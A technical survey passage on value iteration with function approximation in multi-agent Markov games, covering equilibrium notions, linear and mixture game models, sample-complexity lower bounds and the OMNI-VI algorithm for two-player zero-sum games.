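# Value iteration with function approximation in multi-agent Markov games: linear and general function classes

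## Markov games, equilibria and backward induction

A Markov game models several players acting over a sequence of steps in a shared environment. At each step, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each player then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a random new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and all the players' actions. With one player, the model is a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning. With one state and one step, it is a matrix game such as rock, paper, scissors. Game theorists mostly use the name "stochastic game", under which Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model for two players with opposed interests. Fink and Takahashi extended Shapley's existence result to any finite number of players in 1964 (Farina, 2024, *Markov (aka stochastic) games*).

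Value iteration solves a Markov game of fixed length by starting at the last step and working back to the first. The plain form keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and actions, which is too large to store for most interesting games. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) puts the number of potential states in Go at 3³⁶¹. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of known features, and fits the parameters to data. Researchers understood value iteration with function approximation for one player before they understood it for several, and most methods for games adapt the one-player method.

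### Players, policies and values

An episodic Markov game has a set of states, a finite set of actions for each of m players, and a horizon H, the number of steps per episode. Each step h has a reward function for every player and a transition law Pₕ. An episode begins in a state s₁. At step h the players choose a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ), player i receives the reward rₕ,ᵢ(sₕ, a), and the next state is drawn from Pₕ(· | sₕ, a). After step H the game restarts. K is the number of episodes and T = KH is the total number of steps. In the learning problem, the players initially do not know the transition law and have no simulator, so they can sample transitions only from states they reach during play.

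A Markov policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state and step, regardless of how play reached that state. In a finite-horizon game, the policy generally has to depend on the step because good behaviour depends on how much time is left. If the players randomise independently, their policies together form a product policy. A joint policy may also correlate their choices, as a traffic light does for two drivers.

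The value Vₕ,ᵢ(s) of a joint policy is the total reward that player i can expect from step h onwards, starting from state s. The action-value Qₕ,ᵢ(s, a) is the same expectation when the players first take the joint action a and only then follow the policy. A one-step recursion, the Bellman equation, links the two:

Qₕ,ᵢ(s, a) = rₕ,ᵢ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁,ᵢ(s′)], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(· | s, a),

where Vₕ,ᵢ(s) is the average of Qₕ,ᵢ(s, a) over the joint actions that the policy draws, and the value after the last step is zero.

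If every player except i follows a fixed Markov policy, player i can average the others' random choices into the rewards and transitions, which leaves a one-player Markov decision process. An optimal policy in that process is a best response. Cui and colleagues note that there is always a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every state and step. Much of the theory of learning in games relies on this reduction because it lets single-agent methods determine whether a player could do better by changing policy.

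In a two-player zero-sum game the rewards of the players add up to zero, so one reward function is enough: player 1, with policy π, maximises it, and player 2, with policy ν, minimises it. Write V₁(π, ν) for the value of the pair from the initial state, V₁(†, ν) for the value when player 1 best-responds to ν, and V₁(π, †) for the value when player 2 best-responds to π. The duality gap is

gap(π, ν) = V₁(†, ν) − V₁(π, †).

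The gap is never negative, because the value of the game lies between its two terms (weak duality). V₁(π, ν) also lies between them, so the gap is the sum of two non-negative losses, player 1's if player 2 switches to a best response and player 2's if player 1 does. The gap is zero exactly when neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, use two performance measures for a learner that controls both players. The first is the total duality gap over all K episodes, which with a single player becomes the regret, the reward the learner has forgone by not playing optimally from the start. The second is the sample complexity, the number of episodes the learner needs before it can output a pair of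 policies with gap at most ε. Regret adds up the gaps of all episodes, while sample complexity counts only the episodes, so a learner judged by sample complexity may explore with terrible policies as long as its final pair is good. A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity, because if the total gap over K episodes is small, at least one episode must have a small gap. The reverse does not hold in general.

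### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

With more than two players, or with interests that partly coincide, the field uses three notions of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. The other two allow correlation, and the easiest way to picture them is to imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player their part. In a correlated equilibrium (CE) no player gains by disobeying, even after hearing the recommendation and drawing conclusions from it about what the others will do. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) a player who wants to deviate must commit to another strategy before hearing anything. Formally, a joint policy σ is a CCE if

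V₁,ᵢ(†, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ V₁,ᵢ(σ) for every player i,

where σ₋ᵢ is what remains of σ for the other players once player i ignores it. An ε-approximate equilibrium of any of these kinds allows a gain of up to ε.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because when players act independently, a player's recommendation gives no information about the others' actions. Every CE is a CCE, because ignoring the recommendation and always playing the same action is one way to deviate from it. Rock, paper, scissors shows that a CCE need not be a CE. Suppose the mediator draws one of the six outcomes that are not ties, each with probability 1/6. Each player's action is then uniformly random, so a player who commits in advance to any fixed action earns zero on average, the same as by following the recommendations. The distribution is therefore a CCE. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper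 or scissors with equal probability, and switching to scissors raises the average payoff from 0 to 1/2, so the distribution is not a CE.

The weaker equilibrium notions are used because they are easier to compute. No efficient algorithm is known for finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games, and there is strong evidence that none exists. A CCE of a matrix game, by contrast, can be found by solving a linear program. For two players with n and m actions, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives n + m linear constraints on the joint distribution, one for each fixed action to which a player might deviate.

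In two-player zero-sum games, the marginals of an approximate CCE form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Let σ be an ε-approximate CCE with value v, and let μ and ν be its marginals, the policies the players follow if each keeps their own part of σ but randomises independently. Neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from σ, so V₁(†, ν) ≤ v + ε and V₁(μ, †) ≥ v − ε. Subtracting gives gap(μ, ν) ≤ 2ε, so (μ, ν) is a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. This result has long been known for matrix games. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives a short proof, and *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves the version for Markov games. Cui and colleagues call the three notions equivalent in two-player zero-sum Markov games, but this should be read as a statement about marginals. The rock, paper, scissors distribution is a CCE but not a CE, though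 its marginals are the uniform strategies of the Nash equilibrium.

The argument uses the same v for both players, so it needs their payoffs to be opposite. For example, two players might each earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, while a mediator sends both to action 0 with probability 4/5 and both to action 1 with probability 1/5. They always match, so neither wants to deviate. If they keep the same marginals but randomise independently, they match with probability 16/25 + 1/25 = 17/25, and either player would do better by always choosing action 0, which matches with probability 20/25. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) contains a Markov game with the same numbers, although only one of its players influences the transitions. Outside the zero-sum case, players may therefore need a mediator, or at least shared randomness, to carry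 out the CCE that an algorithm finds.

### One stage game per state and step

In a zero-sum game the optimal values satisfy a recursion much like the single-agent one. Set Vₕ₊₁ to zero for h = H. Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1 and every state s,

Qₕ(s, a, b) = rₕ(s, a, b) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)], and Vₕ(s) = val Qₕ(s, ·, ·),

where a and b are the actions of players 1 and 2, and val denotes the value of a matrix game: the most that player 1 can guarantee with a mixed strategy, which by the minimax theorem equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. The matrix Qₕ(s, ·, ·) is the stage game at state s and step h. Its payoffs combine the immediate reward with everything that is still to come.

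*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a short proof that the recursion yields the true value of the game. Player 1 can guarantee at least the value of the stage game by playing an optimal strategy of the stage game now and an optimal strategy of the shorter game afterwards. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to at most the same value by playing in the same way. These optimal strategies are Markov.

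Shapley's model had no fixed horizon. At each step, play stopped with probability at least s > 0, whatever the players did. Kalogiannis (2021) works through the convergence argument in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Solving all the stage games once maps one vector of values to another and multiplies the distance between any two vectors by at most 1 − s, so repeated solving converges to a unique fixed point. When the horizon is a finite number of steps H, H sweeps give the exact values without a contraction. Both settings rely on a fact from Shapley's proof that if two matrices differ by at most e in every entry, the values of their games differ by at most e. An estimation error of at most e in the stage games at every step therefore shifts the value at step 1 by at most He, so errors add over the horizon rather than multiply.

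Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to learning from experience. Standard one-player Q-learning updates an estimate of Q after each observed transition, using the largest entry for the next state as that state's value. Littman's minimax-Q indexes the table by both players' actions and instead uses the value of the matrix game formed by the next state's entries. A linear program computes this value by maximizing a number v over the probabilities of player 1's actions, subject to the expected payoff against each opponent action being at least v. The solution is often random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where any deterministic strategy loses to an opponent who has worked it out.

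Littman tested this on a soccer game played on a 4 × 5 grid, training two policies by minimax-Q and two by ordinary Q-learning for a million steps each. Against a random opponent, all four won more than 99% of their games. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, and the Q-learning policies won none. An exact solution would guarantee 50%, and Littman attributed the minimax-Q shortfall to incomplete training. Performance against an arbitrary opponent is a poor guide to the duality gap, which measures performance against the worst-case opponent.

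The recursion has the same form for many players with general rewards. Farina describes it with a Nash equilibrium of each stage game in place of the minimax value, and each player's expected payoff in that equilibrium becomes the player's value for the state. Using a CCE in every stage game also works and produces a Markov CCE of the whole game. This follows by backward induction. If no player can gain by deviating from step h + 1 onwards, then a deviation that starts at step h can only gain through the stage game at step h, and the CCE there rules that out.

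### A two-step example

Let H = 2 and let each player have two actions, first and second. The reward at step 1 is zero. If the players choose matching actions, the game moves to state M; otherwise it moves to state Z, where all rewards are zero. At M, player 1 receives 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise.

Backward induction starts at step 2. At Z the value is 0. At M, if player 1 chooses the first action with probability p, player 2 can hold the payoff to the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best choice is p = 1/2 and the value is 1/2. Step 1 has no immediate reward, so its stage game holds only these continuation values:

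| Player 1's action | Player 2 chooses first | Player 2 chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1/2 | 0 |
| second | 0 | 1/2 |

This is the game at M with all payoffs halved, so its value is 1/4, and both players should again randomise evenly.

Suppose that player 1's policy π always chooses the first row at step 1 and plays optimally afterwards, while player 2 follows the optimal policy ν*. The value of this pair is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as in equilibrium, so the observed rewards show no sign of a mistake. But player 2 can exploit π by always choosing the second column, which sends the game to Z, so V₁(π, †) = 0. Player 1 cannot get more than 1/4 against ν*, so V₁(†, ν*) = 1/4 and the duality gap is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4. The whole gap comes from player 1's policy, since ν* is optimal.

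### Learning from samples with one player

So far the transition law has been known. A learner that does not know it must estimate the expectation of Vₕ₊₁ from observed transitions and decide where to gather them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, solved this problem for one player, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known d-dimensional feature vector φ(s, a). Their algorithm, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), was the first in this setting with polynomial bounds on both running time and number of samples without a simulator or further assumptions.

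Before each episode the algorithm runs backwards over the steps. At step h it takes every transition (s, a, r, s′) that it saw at this step in earlier episodes and forms the target y = r + maxₐ′ Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′) from the estimate it has just made for step h + 1. It then fits the targets by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights:

Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ, w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φy.

The fitted value wᵀφ(s, a) would do if the data covered every direction of the feature space. Since they do not, the algorithm adds a bonus and caps the result at H, the largest possible value:

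Qₕ(s, a) = min{ wᵀφ(s, a) + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H }.

It then plays the next episode greedily, taking the action with the largest Qₕ at each step.

The expression under the root is larger when the data contain less information about the direction φ(s, a). In the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own feature, Λ is diagonal and the bonus with λ = 1 is β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits to the pair. With general features, Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as an effective number of visits. A pair that the learner has never tried can then have a small bonus because the learner has often tried similar pairs.

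With β of order dH, up to a logarithmic factor, the estimates are optimistic: with high probability Qₕ is at least the true optimal value everywhere. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the difference between the estimated value of the initial state and the value the policy actually earns, which is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the path. When these bonuses are small, the policy is close to optimal, and when they are large, the visit adds data in the directions where data were missing. A standard argument from linear bandits (the one-step version of the problem) shows that the terms √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) at one step sum to about √(dK) over K episodes. Multiplying by β ≈ dH and by the H steps gives the theorem's total regret of about dH × H × √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K), or √(d³H³T) in terms of the total number of steps T, which does not depend on the number of states or actions.

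Ordinary regression theory assumes that the targets do not depend on the data used for the fit, but here the function Vₕ₊₁ in the targets comes from the same past episodes. The same difficulty arises in every extension to games. Jin and colleagues handle it by proving the error bound for all functions of the form that the algorithm can produce at once. They cover this class with a finite net, which is possible because d weights, one d × d matrix and one number describe each function. The argument requires a larger β, which adds a factor of √d to the regret. If the linear assumption fails by a small amount ζ, the regret grows by a term of order ζdHT. The per-step average of this term does not shrink as T grows, but it is small when ζ is small.

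*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) later removed the excess factor of √(dH) in LSVI-UCB's regret. Its algorithm weights each transition by the inverse of its estimated variance, so noisier transitions count less in the regression. It also forces its value estimates to decrease over time and recomputes its policy only about log K times. For large K, the algorithm's regret is d√(H³K), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

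To turn the original bound into a sample complexity, divide by K. The average regret per episode is √(d³H⁴/K), which falls below ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Jin and colleagues give this figure as a number of steps, which is smaller by a factor of H than their regret bound seems to support; Cui and colleagues list it as the sample complexity of the two-player extension.)

### What other players change

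LSVI-UCB computes the value of the next state as a maximum over actions, whereas in a game that value comes from an equilibrium computation. This adds little difficulty when the stage game is zero-sum with known payoffs, because a linear program finds the value and small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the result. Optimism makes the problem harder during learning. Player 1 needs estimates that err upwards and player 2 needs estimates that err downwards, so the two players face different payoff matrices, and the stage game the algorithm has to solve is no longer zero-sum even though the true game is. Xie and colleagues identified this problem and addressed it by computing a CCE of each such stage game. In general-sum games, a stage game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the values passed back to earlier steps also depend on which equilibrium the algorithm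 picks.

Learning is also harder because the quantity a player estimates can change while the game stays the same. In the two-step example, suppose player 1 tracks only its own actions at step 1 and both players play optimally at step 2. The first row is worth 1/2 while player 2 always chooses the first column, and 0 once player 2 moves to the second column. A regression that pools the old and new episodes gives an estimate in between, which is correct against the average of player 2's past policies but wrong against the current one. Estimating a function of both players' actions removes this source of change because the function then takes player 2's choice as an input. But the number of joint actions multiplies with each additional player, so ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions and only 20 individual ones. Even with joint actions as inputs, the target at step h contains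 the value at step h + 1, which changes whenever the players revise their later policies.

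## Which games have value functions that features can represent

Regression on features can recover the right action-values only if the features can represent them. Jin and colleagues ensured this in the single-player case by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The same assumption works for games if the features depend on both the state and the joint action.

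### Linear Markov games

In a two-player linear Markov game, as Xie and colleagues define it, a known feature map φ assigns a d-dimensional vector to every state and pair of actions, and for every step h

rₕ(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)ᵀθₕ and Pₕ(· | s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)ᵀμₕ(·).

The vector θₕ has d unknown entries, and μₕ consists of d unknown signed measures. A signed measure assigns weights to sets of states as a probability distribution does, but the weights may be negative and need not add up to one. Xie and colleagues scale everything so that φ has length at most 1, and θₕ and the vector of total weights μₕ(S) each have length at most √d.

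The model is easiest to picture when the entries of φ are non-negative and add up to one, and each of the d measures is a probability distribution. The game then has d fixed distributions over next states at each step, and the joint action only sets the probability of drawing the next state from each one.

Linearity of the action-values follows in one line. For any pair of policies, the Bellman equation gives

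Qₕ(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)ᵀθₕ + ∫ Vₕ₊₁(s′) φ(s, a, b)ᵀdμₕ(s′) = φ(s, a, b)ᵀ(θₕ + ∫ Vₕ₊₁(s′) dμₕ(s′)).

The bracket is a vector of d numbers that depends on the policies but not on s, a or b. A best response is itself a policy, so best-response and equilibrium action-values are linear too. The argument requires only that Vₕ₊₁ be a bounded function, so it also works for a poor estimate of the value, or for an estimate with an exploration bonus added (the property that later papers call optimistic closure).

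With more than two players, each player has their own θ, all players share μ, and the proof does not change. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still relies on this model for n players, and describes it as an assumption about how the data arise rather than about the policies. Policies and state values can be highly non-linear because a player finds them by solving a matrix game.

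Two features are enough for the two-step game of the previous section. The feature vector φ is (1, 0) when the actions match in the starting state or in M, and (0, 1) otherwise. The parameters are θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = (1, 0). At step 1, the first measure puts all its mass on M and the second puts all its mass on Z, so the weights of Q₁ are the values of M and Z at step 2. These are (1/2, 0) in equilibrium, and (0, 0) if player 1 always chooses the first action at M and player 2 always chooses the second. A table would need twelve entries per step, for three states and four joint actions.

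Tabular games are the special case d = S·A·B, where S, A and B are the numbers of states and of each player's actions. The feature vector has a single 1 in the position of the triple (s, a, b), θₕ lists the rewards, and each measure is the transition distribution of one triple. Guarantees that depend on d are then no stronger than guarantees for tables. Turn-based games also fit, with features that ignore the action of the player who is not moving.

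### Linear mixture games

Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, put the linearity in a different place. In a linear mixture game

Pₕ(s′ | s, a, b) = ⟨φ(s′ | s, a, b), θₕ⟩.

The known features now also take the next state as input, and only the d numbers in θₕ are unknown. Chen and colleagues also take the rewards as known. The model suits a designer who has d candidate simulators of the game and believes the true transition probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, with unknown weights.

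The expected value of the next state is ⟨φ_V(s, a, b), θₕ⟩, where φ_V(s, a, b) is the sum of φ(s′ | s, a, b)V(s′) over next states. Estimating θₕ is still a linear regression, but its inputs depend on V, so the action-values of different policies are linear in different features. Computing the inputs requires summing over next states, which can be slow when there are many.

Chen and colleagues use a simple game to show that a mixture game need not be linear. The state is an integer, the actions are natural numbers, and at each step the state rises by a Poisson-distributed amount with mean a + b:

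P(s′ | s, a, b) = (a + b)^(s′−s) e^(−(a+b)) / (s′ − s)! for s′ ≥ s.

This law is written as a mixture of d components, but all the components have the same formula, so d = 1 is enough. In a linear game with d features, by contrast, all the transition distributions lie in the span of d measures. Poisson distributions with different means are linearly independent, so d + 1 different values of a + b give more distributions than the span can contain, and no finite d works. If each player has only the n actions 0 to n − 1, the sum takes 2n − 1 values, so a linear model needs at least 2n − 1 features, while a mixture model needs one.

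Chen and colleagues also state that linear games need not be mixture games, but their example does not show this. The claim holds only if the mixture features are fixed before the game is known, because any single game is a mixture game with d = 1 if the known features are its true transition probabilities. The two models differ in what the learner must know beforehand. Suppose the next state is drawn from an unknown distribution over S states, whatever the players do. A linear model covers every such game with the single feature φ = 1, while a mixture model with one fixed feature map needs d = S.

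### Weaker conditions

Xie and colleagues point out that assuming linear rewards and transitions is strictly stronger than assuming linear value functions. Most of the weaker conditions concern the Bellman backup of a function f, which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the matrix game f(s′, ·, ·) at the next state.

*The Power of Exploiter* (2021) states two conditions, realizability and completeness, for a general class F of candidate functions. Realizability requires F to contain the equilibrium action-values. In games, F must also contain, for every policy player 1 could derive from a function in F, the action-values of that policy against a best-responding opponent. Completeness requires the backup of every function in F to lie in an auxiliary class G, both for the ordinary backup and for the one in which player 1 follows a fixed policy derived from F and only player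 2 optimises. Both conditions can be relaxed to hold up to a fixed error. When each player has separate features of their own action, the backup also averages over the other players' policies, and completeness takes a different form.

When G = F, completeness implies realizability, because applying the backups in turn, starting from the zero function after step H, produces exactly the value functions that realizability requires F to contain, and each result stays in F. Linear games always satisfy completeness with G = F when F is the class of linear functions, and some games that are not linear satisfy it too.

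| Condition on the features | Follows from |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions are linear | (the starting assumption) |
| Completeness: backups of linear functions are linear | linear rewards and transitions |
| Q is linear for every pair of policies | linear rewards and transitions |
| Realizability: equilibrium Q and the relevant best-response Q are linear | completeness, or linear Q for every pair |
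| Only the equilibrium Q is linear | realizability |

The two middle conditions, completeness and linear Q for every pair, do not imply each other, as two examples with one player and two steps show. Suppose actions a and b at step 1 have the same features but lead to different states, x and y. In both states one action has reward 1 and another has reward 0, with the same features in x as in y. Every backup then gives a and b equal values, so completeness holds. But a policy that takes the good action in x and the bad one in y gives a and b the values 1 and 0, which identical features cannot represent. Suppose instead that all rewards are zero and the features at step 2 distinguish x from y. Every policy then has Q = 0, which is linear, but the backup of a function equal to 1 at x and 0 at y gives a and b different values, so it is not linear.

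In this second case, the class containing only the zero function is complete, but the larger class of all linear functions is not. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) makes the general point that adding functions to a class never harms realizability but can break completeness.

Value iteration has this problem because at step h it fits the backup of the current estimate, which may be far from the true value function. Chen and Jiang explain why a learner cannot avoid the problem by directly minimising the squared difference between f(s, a) and the reward plus the estimated value of the observed next state. Even with unlimited data, that objective equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the next state's value, so it penalises functions whose next values vary a lot, including correct ones. The learner can estimate this variance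 with a second regression over G and subtract it, but only if G contains the backup of f. If a simulator can draw several next states from the same state and action, realizability is enough.

### Why a linear equilibrium Q is not enough

The weakest condition in the table would be the most attractive, because an approximately optimal policy needs only the optimal Q. But it isn't enough for sample-efficient learning even with one player, the special case where player 2 has a single action. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that finding a good policy can take a number of samples exponential in min(d, H), even with a simulator that can sample any state and action on request.

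The construction has exponentially many actions with nearly orthogonal feature vectors, which is possible in high dimensions. The same secret action is best in every state, and the unknown weight vector points along its features, so trying any other action reveals almost nothing. The states form a tree. Ordinary actions lead one level deeper, while the secret action leaves the tree and yields its full value immediately. At the last level the rewards are random, and they differ so little between actions that detecting the difference takes exponentially many samples. The difference in value grows by at least a constant factor at each level towards the root, where a wrong action is worth at least 1/4 less than the secret one. The planner must therefore either guess the secret action among exponentially many or detect the tiny differences at the last level.

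Randomness matters here, even though the construction uses it only in the last rewards. Weisz and colleagues cite an earlier result that in fully deterministic problems a planner needs to act suboptimally in at most d episodes. They also show that least-squares value iteration reaches accuracy δ with about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² samples, which is manageable only for very short horizons.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a learner without a simulator still needs exponentially many samples when the best action beats the second best by a constant margin in every state, so tiny differences don't cause all the difficulty. The construction again uses exponentially many nearly orthogonal unit vectors v(1), …, v(m), with inner products of at most 1/6 in absolute value. Each vector corresponds to one state and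 one action, and there is also a terminal state, which gives no further reward. Taking action j in state i gives reward −p/3 and leads to state j with probability p = ⟨v(i), v(j)⟩ + 1/3, and otherwise to the terminal state. The exception is a secret action a*, which leads straight to the terminal state and gives reward p, with j = a*.

Since it is best to take a* immediately, state j is worth ⟨v(j), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3. Action j in state i is therefore worth

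−p/3 + p(⟨v(j), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3) = p⟨v(j), v(a*)⟩,

which is linear in the unknown vector v(a*) with known features p·v(j). (Repeating the current state's own action is a special case with a fixed payment.) The margin between the best and second-best actions is at least 1/24. But the learner finds out about a* only by happening to try it, or by staying out of the terminal state until the last step, where the rewards depend on v(a*). The probability p never exceeds 1/2, so reaching the last step takes about 2^H episodes.

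With a simulator, the learner could start at the last step and read off v(a*) from the rewards. Polynomially many samples are enough in general with a simulator and a constant margin, so the result of Wang and colleagues also separates learning by play from learning with a simulator.

Both lower bounds use exponentially many actions, so they do not rule out efficient learning with few actions. But games with many players can easily have that many joint actions. Under the next stronger condition, that Q is linear for every policy, Weisz and colleagues note that known one-player algorithms need only polynomially many simulator samples.

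### Early work that assumed well-spread data

Early papers on function approximation in games did not address exploration and assumed that the data already covered the game. They mostly studied discounted games, which have no fixed end and weight a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In these games, 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, first presented in 2002, proved what they believed to be the first error bounds of this kind for games. Let ε be the largest difference between an estimate Q and its Bellman backup. Then Q is within ε/(1 − γ) of the equilibrium action-values, and the policy that solves the stage games of Q loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) against a best response. The proof needs only the contraction property that Shapley had used. Lagoudakis and Parr regarded the bounds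 as motivation rather than practical guarantees, because nobody can compute ε in a large game.

Lagoudakis and Parr's algorithm fits a linear Q to a fixed set of transitions and reuses them each time the policy changes. On a 4 × 4 version of Littman's soccer game, it used 900 weights instead of 12,000 table entries. It learned from at most 500 games of random play and improved with more data, though approximation error may have kept it from playing as well as the optimal player. Policies trained on an 8 × 8 grid also played reasonably well on a 40 × 40 grid, which has about 128 million action-values. Lagoudakis and Parr did not train on the larger grid because players moving at random there would seldom meet or score.

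Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced the worst-case error over all states with an average, which is what regression actually controls. Their analysis covers a family of algorithms that includes approximate value iteration. At iteration j the algorithm makes an error εⱼ in fitting the values and an error ε′ⱼ in solving the stage games. Let Lₖ(s) be what player 1's k-th policy loses from state s against a best response, compared with the value of the game. Then

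‖Lₖ‖ ≤ 2(γ − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)² · C₁^(1/p) · sup‖εⱼ‖ + (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)² · C₀^(1/p) · sup‖ε′ⱼ‖ + 2γᵏ/(1 − γ) · Cₖ^(1/p) · D₀.

The norm on the left averages p-th powers over ρ, a distribution of states that matter to the user. The norms on the right average higher powers over σ, the distribution of the data. D₀ measures the error of the initial guess, and its term vanishes as k grows. In the worst-case version of the bound, where the constants C drop out, the loss approaches at most (2γε + ε′)/(1 − γ)².

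The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because errors accumulate twice. Each iteration multiplies the previous error by γ and adds a new one, so fitting errors build up to ε/(1 − γ). The final policy then acts on these inaccurate values at every step of an infinite game, which multiplies the error by another 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the multiplier on ε is 180.

Errors do not accumulate a second time in an episodic game, because the policy changes with the step. As the previous section explained, errors of at most e in the stage games shift the estimated value at step 1 by at most He. This estimate is also within He of what player 1's computed policy guarantees, so the policy loses at most 2He, or 20e for ten steps. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies* (Pérolat, Piot and colleagues, 2016) likewise gives better bounds for discounted games by letting the strategies change over time.

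The constants C₁, C₀ and Cₖ, called concentrability coefficients, carry the assumption about the data. Each is a weighted average, over all numbers of steps j, of the quantity

c(j) = sup over μ₁, ν₁, …, μⱼ, νⱼ of ‖ d(ρP₁⋯Pⱼ)/dσ ‖,

where Pᵢ is the transition law when the players use μᵢ and νᵢ at the i-th step. In words, start from ρ, let both players do anything for j steps, and compare the resulting distribution of states with the data. The supremum includes absurd play by both sides. If some pair of policies reaches a state that the data never include, the constant is infinite and the bound is empty.

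Perolat and colleagues avoided this by sampling states uniformly. They used Alesia, a betting game with a five-square board and budgets of 20 per player, and fitted regression trees to at most 10,000 transitions. The rules allow about 223,000 combinations of state and bets, so the trees had to generalise from under 5% of them. They measured the error of the estimated values against the exact solution but did not report how much a best-responding opponent could win.

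Some games have a large concentrability constant under every data distribution. Suppose each of two players has two actions and every sequence of joint actions leads to a different state. After ten steps there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible states, and some state must receive at most a millionth of the data. The players can reach that state with certainty, so the largest ratio between their state distribution and the data distribution is at least a million. Chen and Jiang proved a similar lower bound for one player, showing that without restrictions on the dynamics, even the most favourable data do not allow learning from polynomially many samples. Assuming a small concentrability constant is thus partly an assumption about the game. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) adopts the definition of Perolat and colleagues and acknowledges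 the same restriction. Recent work on fixed datasets uses narrower coverage conditions.

Linear games of the lottery kind restrict the dynamics enough to bound the ratio. After any step, whatever the players do, the state's distribution is a mixture of the d lotteries for that step, so data drawn equally from all d lotteries keep the ratio at or below d. But the learner is not given the lotteries, and without a simulator it can sample from them only by finding joint actions that lead to them.

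## Optimistic value iteration in linear two-player zero-sum games

Linear games would be easy to learn from well-spread data, but a learner without a simulator has to collect that data by playing. Xie and colleagues solved this exploration problem for two-player zero-sum games. Their algorithm, OMNI-VI (Optimistic Minimax Value Iteration), extends LSVI-UCB, a single-player method that fits action-values by ridge regression and adds a bonus in poorly explored directions. During training, one learner controls both players (self-play). Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so values lie between −H and H, and the duality gap can be as large as 2H.

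### One episode of OMNI-VI

OMNI-VI keeps an upper estimate Q⁺ and a lower estimate Q⁻, with matching state values V⁺ and V⁻, because the two players need estimates that err in opposite directions. All of these are zero after the last step. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following at each step h, working backwards from H to 1.

1. It collects the features from this step of all earlier episodes in the matrix Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ.
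2. It runs two ridge regressions with the same inputs and different targets: w⁺ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ·[r + V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′)] and w⁻ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ·[r + V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′)].
3. It adds the bonus to one fit and subtracts it from the other: Q⁺ₕ = φᵀw⁺ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) and Q⁻ₕ = φᵀw⁻ − β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), both clipped to the range from −H to H.
4. In each state s it forms a stage game in which player 1 tries to make Q⁺ₕ large and player 2 tries to make Q⁻ₕ small, and it finds a CCE σₕ(s) of that game.
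5. It sets V⁺ₕ(s) and V⁻ₕ(s) to the averages of Q⁺ₕ and Q⁻ₕ over the joint actions that σₕ(s) draws.

The players then play the episode. At each state, the learner draws a joint action from σₕ(s) and stores the transition. The theoretical guarantees are for the marginal policies π and ν of σ, so the players need shared randomness during training but not afterwards.

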